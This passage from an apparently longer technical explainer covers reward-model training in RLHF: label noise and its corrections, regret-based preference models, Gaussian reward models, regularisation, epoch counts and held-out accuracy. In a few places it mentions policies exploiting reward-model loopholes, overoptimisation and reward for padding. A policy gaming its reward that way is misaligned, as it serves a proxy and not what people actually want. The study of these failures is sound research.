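| Equal | Declares a tie when the rewards are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of the clip |

B-Pref tested two algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. PrefPPO is a new implementation of the 2017 method. PEBBLE lets the agent explore before anyone labels its behaviour, and rescores all the agent's past experience whenever the reward model changes. Both algorithms did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, and often did badly with Mistake and Stoc. Ibarz and colleagues had found that errors at a similar rate did little harm on most Atari games. However,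 their agents had demonstrations and 6,800 labels, whereas the walking tasks in B-Pref used at most 2,000 labels.

Stoc gave poor results even though it chooses by the same formula that the reward model fits. Having the right kind of noise model did not make up for the information that the noise removed. Another result suggests that ties are useful. On the harder walking task, which uses a four-legged robot, Equal and Skip were more useful than Oracle, although Oracle never makes a mistake. When two clips are nearly equal, a forced choice is accurate but doesn't show how small the difference is.

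Lee and colleagues also tried to make PEBBLE more robust by replacing each label y (1 for the chosen clip, 0 for the other) with 0.9y + 0.05. This is label smoothing, although they describe it as following the 2017 paper and its sequel. On the two-legged walking task, with 500 labels from Mistake and five runs, the gain was marginal. Christiano and colleagues instead altered the predicted probability. When a label contradicts a margin of 5, their method reduces the gradient of the loss with respect to the margin to 0.11 in size, whereas smoothing leaves it at 0.94. The experiment is therefore evidence against smoothing on a single task, and does not test the random-response assumption.

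Chowdhury and colleagues tested a higher noise level on text, flipping 40% of the labels and training on 10,000 comparisons. GPT-2 Large, a small language model, completed film reviews from their first 20 tokens, and an automatic sentiment classifier provided the true reward. Some policies learned from a reward model using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and others used DPO. The table gives the classifier's average score for the reviews each policy wrote at the end of training.

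| Training | Reward model and PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, plain loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% flipped, plain loss | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 40% flipped, label smoothing | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 40% flipped, flip correction | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Flip correction did best in both cases. Smoothing helped the reward model but hurt DPO, and it brought only a marginal gain in B-Pref, so its results are mixed. The reported standard deviations, such as 0.41 for the mean of 0.78, are what we would expect if almost every score were 0 or 1. They measure the spread between reviews, so they don't show how much the averages would vary if Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the training.

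The experiment also suits flip correction unusually well. The flips were random and equally likely on every pair, and Chowdhury and colleagues had discarded all pairs whose true scores differed by 0.1 or less. By their formula, 10,000 labels with 40% flipped are as useful as roughly 400 clean ones, which may be enough to learn that a review should sound positive. A test on Anthropic's dialogue data, which covers helpful and harmless answers, showed smaller differences. With an assumed flip rate of 10%, flip correction improved the win rate of Llama-2-7B over its starting point by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for plain DPO and 39.2% for smoothing. Chowdhury and colleagues also note that Wang and colleagues trained reward models with the smoothed loss in 2024 and reported better results than ordinary RLHF on noisy data.

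### Filtering out suspicious labels

If a reward model is mostly right, the labels to which it assigns the lowest probability are the most likely to be wrong. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to sort labels during training. It relies on the observation that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors, so the loss on wrong labels stays high for a while.

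RIME computes each label's loss under the current reward model and compares it with two thresholds. It keeps labels below the lower threshold, reverses and keeps those above the upper one, and leaves out the rest for that update. The upper threshold is fixed in advance, and the lower one is based on a bound on the loss of flipped labels. If every correct label has a loss of at most ρ, the reward model gives each correct answer a probability of at least e^(−ρ). A flipped label then has a probability of at most 1 − e^(−ρ), so its loss is at least about −ln ρ + ρ/2. With ρ = 0.1, for example, correct labels have losses of at most 0.1 and flipped labels have losses of at least 2.35, so the two groups are easy to tell apart.

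The gap between the two bounds closes as ρ grows. At ρ = 0.69, the reward model gives some correct labels a probability of only one half, and both bounds are 0.69. The argument therefore holds only if the reward model already ranks every correctly labelled pair correctly, which is least likely when the agent has just begun to do something new, so Cheng and colleagues add a tolerance to the lower threshold. The tolerance grows with the spread of the losses, and its weight shrinks as training goes on.

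A filter that starts from a random network would sort labels at random, and its early mistakes would affect everything it learned later. Cheng and colleagues therefore pretrain the reward model to predict a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. This gives the network a smoother start, and it reduced the drop in performance when the agent moved from free exploration to learning from labels. However, the bonus measures novelty rather than preference, so it gives the filter little help in identifying which early labels are correct.

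Cheng and colleagues added the filter to PEBBLE and tested it on six walking and robot-arm tasks, with a simulated teacher that flipped labels at a chosen rate. They report that RIME clearly outperformed existing methods when labels were noisy, and that the warm start was crucial to this.

A filter goes further than the random-response assumption, which reduces a surprising label's influence but never reverses it. If the reward model has learned to reward a loophole, the labels that would correct it have the highest losses, so RIME may drop them or train on their opposites. Ibarz and colleagues repaired exploits with fresh human labels, so an aggressive filter could weaken one of the most reliable defences in their system.

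### Close comparisons and careless annotators

Most of these experiments flipped every label with the same probability, but people make more errors on close comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model already allows for this. At a margin of 0.5, it gives the worse option a 38% chance of being chosen, and the random-response assumption raises this only to 39%. The assumption raises the chance from 4.7% to 9.3% at a margin of 3, and from 0.2% to 5.2% at a margin of 6. The Bradley-Terry part therefore accounts for hesitation over close pairs, and the random part for slips on easy ones. The gap in agreement between easy and hard comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues reported is consistent with these two sources of error, although it also reflects differences in the labelers' skill.

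Flipping labels uniformly at random is a misleading test in one respect. It puts many errors on easy pairs, where a single wrong label does great damage and a filter can readily find it. Errors on close pairs do less damage each, since the correct margin is small anyway, but no method can detect them from the loss, which is near 0.69 whichever option the labeler picks. A method that works well with 30% or 40% uniform flips may therefore help little on a dataset with the same share of errors if most of them are on close pairs.

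A single shared error rate also ignores differences in how careful annotators are. Suppose half of the labels come from people who are wrong 1% of the time and half from people who are wrong 9% of the time. The average is 5%, as the 2017 formula assumes. But on an easy pair, a careful person's label shifts the log odds of the right answer by 4.6, and a careless person's by 2.3. One careful label should therefore count about as much as two careless ones, but the formula weights them all equally, and a majority vote would side with the two careless people.

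Estimating a separate error rate for each person requires enough overlapping labels to see who disagrees with whom. Projects that collect one label per comparison don't have this overlap. Modelling differences between people can also require many more labels. Cheng and colleagues note that an earlier method, which models the diversity of human preferences, needed about 100 times as many labels as their own experiments.

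### Preferences that only look like mistakes

A label can also contradict the reward model because the model is based on a wrong assumption about how people judge. The 2017 system was built on the assumption that people compare the total reward earned within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also consider where a clip begins and ends. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and stops before the crash. The second shows a car that is about to crash but swerves away and scrapes the wall. The first clip has the higher total, because the scrape lowers the reward and the crash has not happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

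Their alternative is regret, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. In a task without chance events, it is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \left(\text{reward earned in the clip} + V^*(\text{end})\right)$$

where V* is the total future reward that an ideal agent would earn from that position. The speeding car has high regret because it ends in a far worse position than it began in. The chance of preferring a clip is then the logistic function of the difference in regret.

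To test this, Knox and colleagues taught people recruited online to steer a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and roads, coins and roadblocks changed the total by a dollar or two. After discarding people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They fitted only a scale factor for each model and measured the loss on held-out preferences. The loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for always predicting 50–50.

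The regret model's loss was therefore 0.12 lower than guessing, and the summed-reward model's was 0.07 lower. Both losses are still high in absolute terms. A loss of 0.57 means that the model typically gave the actual label a probability of 57%. The losses are high partly because people could answer "same", and ties raise the lowest possible loss. The rest could come from slips, real differences between people, or a way of judging that neither model captures.

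The choice of model affected the final behaviour mainly when labels were scarce. When Knox and colleagues split the preferences into 20 to 100 groups of about 18 to 91 each, reward functions based on regret more often led to a nearly optimal route. With ten groups or fewer, both models always reached nearly optimal performance, though regret was usually slightly ahead. The result comes from one small game with a simple reward, and regret is hard to compute in larger tasks because it requires knowing the best possible behaviour. But some errors that Ibarz and colleagues observed fit the theory. Annotators who rewarded hitting the ball in Breakout may have valued the points that a hit makes possible.

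The distinction may matter less for language models. Knox and colleagues show that the two models coincide when both clips start from the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance events. Two complete answers to the same prompt seem to meet these conditions. Comparisons of unfinished answers, or of an AI agent's separate steps, would not.

Knox and colleagues also show that removing noise can remove information. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal chances. The gamble is worth taking because it averages 0.5. If the prize is 9 instead, the gamble averages −0.5 and is not worth taking. A person who compares the outcomes without error will rank the win first, the safe result second and the loss last in both cases, so no number of these labels would reveal whether to gamble. But if people are less consistent when outcomes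 are close in value, the frequency of their apparent errors shows how large the differences are.

### Several labels per comparison

Developers need several labels for the same pair to learn from those frequencies directly. Repeated labels also help distinguish mistakes from real disagreement. If each label on an obvious pair is wrong 5% of the time, three people will split about 14% of the time. They will split 75% of the time on a pair that divides people evenly. Developers usually keep only the majority's choice, which discards this evidence.

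Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, used the share of annotators who chose each response as the label. If three people out of five prefer A, the label is 0.6, and a Bradley-Terry model can represent this only with a small margin between the two responses' rewards. That is appropriate if the responses are about equally good, but the margin is also small if half the annotators love a response and the other half hate it.

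A Gaussian reward model can distinguish the two cases. It gives each response an average reward r and a standard deviation s, and predicts

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\sqrt{s(A)^2+s(B)^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.8, a difference in averages of 0.5 gives A a 69% chance. With standard deviations of 3 and 4, a difference of 2.5 gives exactly the same chance. Comparisons alone cannot fix the scale, as Fang and colleagues prove: multiplying every average and every standard deviation by the same number changes no prediction. That would be harmless by itself, like a change of units. The practical trouble is that their Gaussian models, when trained only on comparisons, produced averages and standard deviations that were strongly correlated, so the standard deviation added little.

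Their solution is to give each response two further labels, or anchors, which record whether it passes a low and a high threshold of quality. The chances of passing the two thresholds determine the average and standard deviation of the response's quality. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. A response with an 84% chance of passing the low one and a 50% chance of passing the high one must have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the chance of passing the low threshold is 69% instead, the average is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

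Fang and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets with several judgements per pair and tested them on two public benchmarks, RewardBench and PPE-P. The table shows accuracy for two of the datasets, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Reward model | RewardBench, trained on MultiPref | RewardBench, trained on HelpSteer3 | PPE-P, trained on MultiPref | PPE-P, trained on HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
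| Bradley-Terry, majority label | 75.9% | 77.7% | 57.1% | 60.3% |
| Bradley-Terry, share of votes | 71.7% | 79.4% | 59.3% | 60.9% |
| Gaussian, no anchors | 73.2% | 78.7% | 57.7% | 60.3% |
| Gaussian, anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4% | 83.8% | 58.2% | 61.4% |

Keeping the vote shares helped in three of the four columns and lowered the score by about four points in the other. The benefit is clearer when a policy is trained on the reward. Fang and colleagues tested reward models trained on MultiPref, using a larger reward model as the gold standard. Under best-of-n, the three models without anchors performed about equally well. Under PPO, the policy soon overoptimised the majority-label model and the Gaussian model without anchors, but Fang and colleagues report no such rapid overoptimisation of the model trained on vote shares. Its smaller margins on disputed pairs may have given the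 policy less to exploit.

The version with anchors did best overall, but Fang and colleagues derived the anchors from an existing reward model or from the scores of a large language model acting as judge, not from the annotators. The other models in the comparison lacked these scores, so some of the improvement may come from the stronger system's information about answer quality rather than from separating the average from the standard deviation. Best-of-n selection also improved when they ranked responses by a low quantile of the predicted reward, which penalises a large standard deviation. This is better evidence that the standard deviation itself is useful. The same rule would also reject an answer that most people find excellent and a few find unacceptable, so a developer who adopts it is choosing whose objections count as well as reducing error.

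## How do L2 regularisation, dropout and early stopping limit overfitting?

A large network can memorise individual comparisons, including mislabelled ones, even when its loss allows for mistaken labels. Developers limit memorisation by penalising large weights (L2 regularisation), switching off parts of the network at random (dropout), or ending training early. Each method makes it harder for the network to fit a pattern that only a few labels support. The 2017 system used an L2 penalty and dropout, while language-model projects mostly stop training early.

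### The L2 penalty

L2 regularisation adds the squares of the network's weights to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{penalised}} = \sum_i L_i + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j w_j^2$$

Here L_i is the loss on comparison i, w_j is one of the weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty squares each weight, so a single weight of 10 adds as much to it as a hundred weights of 1.

The L2 penalty is equivalent to a prior belief that each weight comes from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a variance of 1/λ. The negative logarithm of that distribution is λw²/2 plus a constant, and the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the labels. By Bayes' rule, the weights that minimise the sum of the two are the most probable given the labels and the prior. A larger λ means a stronger prior belief that the weights are close to zero.

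In a simple case, a reward model has one feature, such as whether a summary contains the main point of the post, and one weight w. In each of ten comparisons, the labeler picks a summary that has the feature over one that lacks it. The reward margin is w every time, so the total loss is 10 ln(1 + e^(−w)). This loss keeps falling as w grows, so nothing stops the predicted probability of the labeler's choice from reaching 0.95 at w = 3 and 0.99995 at w = 10, even though ten labels don't justify that much certainty.

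Now add half the squared weight, so that λ = 1. The loss is lowest where the pull of the labels equals the pull of the penalty:

$$\frac{10}{1+e^{w}} = w \quad\Rightarrow\quad w \approx 1.63, \qquad P \approx 0.84$$

With an L2 penalty, the weight grows with the number of agreeing comparisons. One comparison gives a weight of 0.40 and a predicted chance of 0.60, ten give 1.63 and 0.84, and a hundred give 3.36 and 0.97. If one of the ten labels is wrong, the weight falls to 1.24 and the predicted chance to 0.78. The penalty prevents the reward model from becoming very confident on the basis of a few labels, but it does not identify which labels are wrong.

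### Why the shape of the reward matters and not its scale

In the 2017 system, shrinking the weights did not help by itself, because Christiano and colleagues normalised the rewards before training the policy on them. They set the standard deviation to 1 for the robots and 0.05 for the Atari games. In the one-feature example, weights of 1.63 and 163 produce the same normalised reward. The L2 penalty can therefore help the policy only if it changes the weights relative to one another.

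L2 regularisation limits overfitting when some features have more evidence behind them than others. Suppose labellers prefer the more accurate summary in a hundred comparisons, and in one comparison a labeller, possibly by mistake, prefers a summary with bullet points. The summaries in each comparison differ in only one of these features. With λ = 1, the weight on accuracy settles at 3.36 and the weight on bullet points at 0.40, so accuracy counts 8.4 times as much. Without a penalty, both weights keep growing. By the time the accuracy weight reaches 9.2, the bullet-point weight has reached 4.6, so the single label counts half as much as the other hundred combined. Normalising the rewards doesn't change these ratios, so a policy trained on the unpenalised reward would have a much stronger incentive to add bullet points.

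### How held-out labels set the strength of the penalty

The right value of λ depends on the number of labels, the size of the network and the amount of noise, all of which can change during training. Christiano and colleagues therefore adjusted it continually, with a rule that works as follows for each member of the ensemble:

1. The member trains with the current λ on its own sample of the comparisons, with a fraction 1/e held out.
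2. The system measures its loss on both the training labels and the held-out labels.
3. If the held-out loss is more than 1.5 times the training loss, λ goes up. If it is less than 1.1 times the training loss, λ goes down.

The paper states the target range of 1.1 to 1.5, and the direction of each adjustment follows from how the penalty works. A high ratio means the network fits its training labels much better than new ones, which is overfitting. A ratio close to 1 suggests that the penalty may be preventing the network from learning patterns that would carry over to new labels, so the rule accepts moderate overfitting.

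The held-out comparisons are probably the ones that sampling with replacement misses, although the paper doesn't confirm this. With the 700 comparisons of a robot task, each ensemble member would miss about 257 and train on about 443 different ones. This would be a sensible design. Holding out a random part of the sample instead would put copies of some comparisons in both the training and held-out sets, which would make the held-out loss misleadingly low.

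The rule strengthens the penalty when labels are noisy. Suppose every comparison is easy but 17% of labels are wrong, the error rate estimated earlier for Stiennon and colleagues' labelers. No reward model can achieve a held-out loss below 0.46 on average, because it cannot predict which labels will be wrong. A network that memorises its training labels can reduce its training loss to 0.05, the minimum under the random-response assumption. The ratio of held-out loss to training loss is then at least 9, and λ rises until the training loss is at least 0.30. The developer doesn't need to know the error rate in advance to use this rule.

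However, because the rule depends on the ratio of the two losses, it allows more memorisation, in absolute terms, when the labels are noisier. With the noisy labels above, it allows a gap of 0.15 between the losses. With clean labels, a training loss of 0.06 and a held-out loss of 0.10 would be enough to raise λ, although the gap is only 0.04.

Ties can make the rule adjust the penalty in the wrong direction. If half the labels are ties, they add about 0.35 to both the training and held-out losses. Suppose the average loss on the other half is 0.10 in training and 0.16 on held-out labels, a ratio of 1.6. The ratio over all labels is only 1.08, so the rule would weaken the penalty even though the network is overfitting the comparisons that carry most of the information.

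The held-out loss is also a noisy measurement. With a 17% error rate and 257 held-out labels, its standard error is about 8% of its value. Early in a robot run, with only the first 175 labels available, the standard error is about 16%. The wide target range of 1.1 to 1.5 is therefore sensible, because a narrower one would have made λ change in response to noise.

### Dropout

Dropout sets the output of each unit to zero with a fixed probability at every training step. Christiano and colleagues used a probability of 0.5 in the convolutional layers of the Atari reward model, so each step trained a different random half of each layer. Standard implementations double the remaining outputs to keep the average output the same, and use every unit after training.

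Dropout discourages the network from relying on any one unit. Suppose two features always occur together in the labelled data, for example because the accurate summaries are also the long ones. Without dropout, a total weight of 3 gives a margin of 3 however the network divides it between them. If one feature has all the weight, dropout removes the whole margin half the time and doubles it to 6 the other half, and the average loss is 0.35. If each feature has a weight of 1.5, at least one remains three-quarters of the time, and the average loss is 0.20. Training with dropout therefore spreads the weight over both features.

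An L2 penalty also tends to split the weight between the two features, since 1.5² + 1.5² is half of 3². The benefit of both methods is that a short, accurate summary still earns some reward. The drawback is that length also earns reward, because neither method can identify which feature the labelers cared about. Having labelers compare a short, accurate summary with a long, inaccurate one would show which it was.

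Dropout doesn't limit confidence the way L2 does. In the example with ten agreeing comparisons, the average loss with dropout still falls as the weight grows, so the weight has no upper limit. It made sense to use both methods on Atari because the convolutional layers also used batch normalisation, which rescales each filter's output to a standard range. Shrinking a filter's weights then leaves its output unchanged, so the L2 penalty could directly restrain only the last two layers, while dropout acted on the convolutional ones.

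### Early stopping

Early stopping means ending training when the loss on held-out labels stops improving. If the weights start at zero, stopping early keeps them small, and it has almost the same effect as an L2 penalty. In the one-feature example with n agreeing comparisons, training by small steps down the gradient gives

$$w + e^{w} = 1 + nt$$

where t is the step size multiplied by the number of steps. The table compares the resulting weights.

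| Agreeing comparisons | L2 penalty, λ = 1 | Stop at t = 1 | Stop at t = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 4.57 |
| 10 | 1.63 | 2.18 | 6.90 |
| 100 | 3.36 | 4.57 | 9.21 |

Patterns with many labels produce a larger gradient, so the network learns them sooner. At t = 1, the weight supported by a hundred labels is about ten times the weight supported by one, which is close to the ratio under the L2 penalty. By t = 100, the ratio has fallen to two. Early stopping also needs no extra term in the loss and saves computing time.

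### One epoch or two?

The 2017 Atari reward model processed about one label for every ten steps of the agent, over 50 million steps. It kept only the latest 3,000 labels, so it trained for more than 1,600 epochs, or passes through the stored data. Without strong regularisation, so much repetition would probably have led to memorisation.

Language-model projects went to the opposite extreme. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* used a single epoch for its 6-billion-parameter reward model. Further epochs quickly overfitted the training data and clearly worsened the validation loss, whereas changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference. Gao and colleagues similarly found that four passes over the same labels brought no gain.

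The same concern led the project to group its comparisons by prompt. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 comparisons, and each response appears in eight of them. If a developer shuffles all comparisons together, the network may train on the same response in eight separate steps, so a single epoch repeats the data much as several epochs would. If all 36 comparisons are in the same batch, the network trains on each response in only one step. This also takes less compute, because the network scores each response once instead of eight times.

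Later projects often trained for longer. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of how RLHF rewards length, trained until accuracy on held-out comparisons stopped rising, usually after one or two epochs. Accuracy did not drop significantly even after five epochs. *HelpSteer2* (2024) used two epochs for reward models with 70 billion and 340 billion parameters, although these models learned to predict ratings of five qualities rather than comparisons.

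The results for five epochs seem to conflict with OpenAI's because the two projects measured different things. Suppose a reward model ranks 70% of held-out pairs correctly. If the two rewards in every pair differ by 1, its loss is 0.61. If further training increases every difference to 4, its loss doubles to 1.22, while its accuracy stays at 70%. Extra epochs can therefore make a reward model badly overconfident without changing how it ranks responses. This overconfidence does little harm under best-of-n, which uses only the ranking, but it can matter when the reward is balanced against a KL penalty of fixed strength.

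Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) provide the most systematic evidence on epochs in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark on which a reward model usually has to pick the one correct response out of four. They trained 120 reward models for one, two or three epochs, using three learning rates and several starting models. Of the best reward models for each of 18 combinations of starting model and training data, eight had trained for two epochs, although the standard advice is to stop after one.

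This shows that a second epoch is often harmless, but it is weaker evidence that it helps. Malik and colleagues picked the winners by their scores on the benchmark itself, so a small or accidental advantage was enough to put a two-epoch model on the list. They also ran reinforcement learning with reward models trained for several epochs and found no inherent harm. However, the policies performed about equally well with all reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark, so the test could have missed a moderate loss of reward model quality. The labels may also explain part of the difference from OpenAI's result. One of the two training sets contained 270,000 judgements by GPT-4o, which are probably more consistent than those of a group of human labelers and therefore less harmful to memorise.

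The right number of epochs also depends on how much of the network is trained. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) set aside 1% of their training data to choose this number. Most of their runs used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. With LoRA, the validation loss levelled off during the second epoch, and a third epoch brought no improvement. When they updated all the weights, they trained for only one epoch because they considered full training more prone to overfitting.

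*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) also used two epochs, fine-tuning Gemma models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters on about 70,000 comparisons. A one-epoch limit is therefore no longer standard, and checking the model against held-out labels after each epoch is safer than copying another project's epoch count.

### Weight decay on a pretrained model

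Many projects still use an optimiser with a form of L2 regularisation built in. AdamW, the optimiser in the 2026 recipe, can apply weight decay, which multiplies every weight at each step by 1 − ηλ, a number slightly below 1. Here η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay.

Weight decay has almost no effect at the learning rates used for fine-tuning. The 2026 recipe uses a batch size of 256, which gives about 550 steps over two epochs, and a learning rate that starts at 0.000002 and falls gradually. Even with λ at 0.1, a fairly high setting, the decay would shrink each weight by about 0.005% over the whole run. A weight of 0.02 would shrink by roughly a millionth, whereas the gradient updates could move it by up to about 0.0005. The small learning rate and low number of steps limit overfitting far more than the decay does.

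Stronger decay might do harm. A prior centred on zero makes sense for a small network that starts from random weights, but the weights of a pretrained model already contain what it has learned about language. *Would I Lie To You?* (2024), which adds a reward output to an ordinary language model, points out that weight decay can contribute to the loss of these abilities during fine-tuning. Its alternative penalises the distance from the starting weights:

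$$\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_j \left(w_j - w_j^{\text{start}}\right)^2$$

An L2 penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights is equivalent to a Gaussian prior centred on those weights, whereas ordinary L2 regularisation centres the prior on zero. Early stopping has a similar effect on a pretrained model, since a short run can't move the weights far from their starting values.

There is little evidence on how much L2 alone helps a reward model. The 2017 removal experiments did test dropping only the L2 penalty, but with error-free labels and a tiny network. Malik and colleagues describe mainly varying the learning rate and the number of epochs across their 120 runs, so we can't tell from their results what weight decay adds. Weight decay barely changes the weights in a typical fine-tuning run, so finding no effect there would be little evidence about L2 at strengths large enough to matter.

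### Protecting the hidden states

More recent methods penalise changes in what the network computes instead of the size of its weights. A language model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which it uses to predict the next word. To build a reward model, developers usually replace the word-predicting layer with a new layer that outputs a score. The new layer starts with random weights, and Yang and colleagues argue that training through it can distort the hidden states and make the reward model worse on unfamiliar text.

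Their method, GRM, keeps the word-predicting layer alongside the new one and trains both:

$$L_{\text{total}} = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{text}}$$

In the version that worked most reliably, the text loss falls as the model gives the chosen response a higher probability. This keeps the hidden states useful for generating text. The default α is 0.01, and performance on unfamiliar data was worse at both 0 and 0.1. A mislabelled pair also affects the text loss, but probably less seriously, since the wrongly chosen response is usually still fluent.

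The table gives accuracy for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on different numbers of comparisons from the Unified-Feedback dataset. HHH-Alignment tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness on data unlike the training set. The frozen model keeps the original hidden states and trains only the new layers.

| Reward model | Unified-Feedback, 8,000 / 40,000 / 400,000 labels | HHH-Alignment, 8,000 / 40,000 / 400,000 labels |
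|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 62.2 / 63.9 / 63.8 | 68.8 / 68.6 / 66.4 |
| Ordinary training | 66.1 / 68.8 / 72.1 | 65.1 / 70.3 / 73.4 |
| Ensemble of three | – / 69.9 / 72.8 | – / 72.2 / 76.8 |
| GRM | 69.0 / 71.5 / 73.2 | 71.9 / 78.7 / 79.8 |

With 8,000 labels, ordinary training beat the frozen model on familiar data but lost to it on HHH-Alignment, which supports the idea that fine-tuning on few labels damages hidden states that were already useful. GRM beat both, by a much larger margin on unfamiliar data. It also beat an ensemble of three reward models in these columns while training only one. With 400,000 labels, the ensemble scored slightly higher on a third test, MT-Bench (73.7 against 73.4).

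The benefit carried over to selecting responses and training policies. Yang and colleagues trained reward models on 20,000 comparisons labelled by a gold reward model. Under best-of-n with up to 405 responses, GRM built on a 7-billion-parameter model reached an average gold score of 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary reward model. Under PPO, the gold scores of the other methods began to fall early in training while GRM's kept rising. These runs used no KL penalty, so they were a harsh test of the reward models. When Yang and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels at random, GRM's gold score still peaked above 1.0 and fell little afterwards. They acknowledge that artificial flips may not resemble real mistakes.

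*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), a later replication, suggests that the gain depends on the starting model. It retested GRM on two sizes of training set. With the original Gemma model, GRM raised accuracy on HHH-Alignment from 61.5 to 76.0 on one set and from 73.3 to 83.3 on the other. With the newer Gemma 2 model, the gains shrank to about 2.6 points on average. On RewardBench, an older and easier benchmark than RewardBench 2, GRM with Gemma 2 scored 78.8 against 67.5 for ordinary training on one set, and 75.8 against 76.4 on the other. A stronger starting model may have less need of the extra loss.

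### Penalising the rewards themselves

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, also trace overconfidence to the hidden states. The score is the product of the hidden state and the final layer's weights. In their runs the overall size of those weights stayed close to its starting value of 1, so margins grew because the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses moved apart. An L2 penalty on the final layer would therefore have had little growth to restrain.

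Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds the square of the average reward in each training batch B:

$$L = L_{\text{Bradley-Terry}} + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{2|B|}\sum_{i \in B}\big(r(x_i, y_i^{\text{chosen}}) + r(x_i, y_i^{\text{rejected}})\big)\right)^2$$

The formula squares the average reward in a batch, so its gradient with respect to the reward is the same for every response. A batch with rewards of 50 and −50 incurs no penalty, because the average is zero. Hong and colleagues explain that the formula pulls each reward back in proportion to its own size, which would penalise extreme scores, but that would require averaging the squared rewards.

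Another explanation, which fits the formula better, is that the penalty keeps the scores for different prompts on a common level, much like the centring penalties that some ensembles use. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the margin between responses to the same prompt, so it allows both responses to one prompt to score around 20 and both responses to another around −20. If the average reward varies between prompts with variance v, the average of a batch has variance v/|B|, and the penalty reduces this variation. Hong and colleagues did not test this explanation against their own.

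The method improved robustness in their experiments. They trained reward models on 51,200 comparisons labelled by a gold reward model, then tested them on new prompts and on responses from language models that had not contributed to the training data. With ordinary training, Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings that is 1 when they match exactly, fell from 0.705 with new prompts alone to 0.587 when the responses also came from new models. Reward models trained with the sum-to-zero penalty agreed best with the gold model across the tests. Dividing the rewards by their size, which removes the effect of scale completely, did worse than ordinary training, so the size of the rewards seems to carry useful information.

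The results were more mixed with an 8-billion-parameter model and no gold reward model. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark that groups comparisons by difficulty.

| Strength of penalty (λ) | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

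The penalty raised accuracy on hard comparisons by up to eight points and lowered it on easy ones by almost as much, leaving the overall score unchanged. Another team had already trained the unpenalised model, so its training could have differed in other ways. But it performed almost identically to the model with the weakest penalty, which suggests that the penalty caused the changes. Hong and colleagues consider the trade-off worthwhile because earlier work found that accuracy on hard comparisons best predicts the quality of the trained policy, while accuracy on easy ones hardly predicts it.

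They then trained a small policy against reward models with and without the penalty. With GPT-4 as the judge, the policy's length-adjusted win rate was 9.02% with the penalty and 8.41% without it. Hong and colleagues call this a 7% gain, but that figure is relative, and the absolute difference of 0.6 percentage points is only weak evidence of an improvement. Response length changed much more, falling from an average of 2,180 without the penalty to 1,337 with it. The win rate did not fall, so the penalised reward model probably rewarded padding less.

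A penalty can also target a specific weakness. *reWordBench* (2025) trains reward models to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same text. On the Chat Hard part of RewardBench, this roughly halved the accuracy lost when inputs were reworded, and it also helped with kinds of rewording not covered in training. When used for alignment, these reward models produced outputs that won up to 59% of comparisons against those from a standard reward model. The method needs no extra human labels, but the developer has to know in advance which changes to a text should not affect its score.

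## What can accuracy on held-out labels show about a reward model?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out labels, meaning the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the option the labeller chose. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time. A reward model with 95% accuracy on its training labels and 65% on held-out ones has probably memorised much of its training data. One that stays near 50% on both has failed to learn, perhaps because of a bug or a shortage of labels. Checking for these problems takes little compute because it doesn't require training a policy.

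However, as in the Pong example, held-out labels reveal little about the behaviour that a policy moves towards during training, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also points out. Suppose a reward model greatly overrates one response in a thousand. That error affects only about 0.2% of held-out comparisons. But with best-of-1,000 sampling, an overrated response will turn up for about 63% of prompts and will usually score highest.

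### The ceiling set by noisy labels

Let a be the reward model's true accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it favours the better option, and let ε be the share of held-out labels that are wrong. The reward model matches a label when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the observed accuracy is

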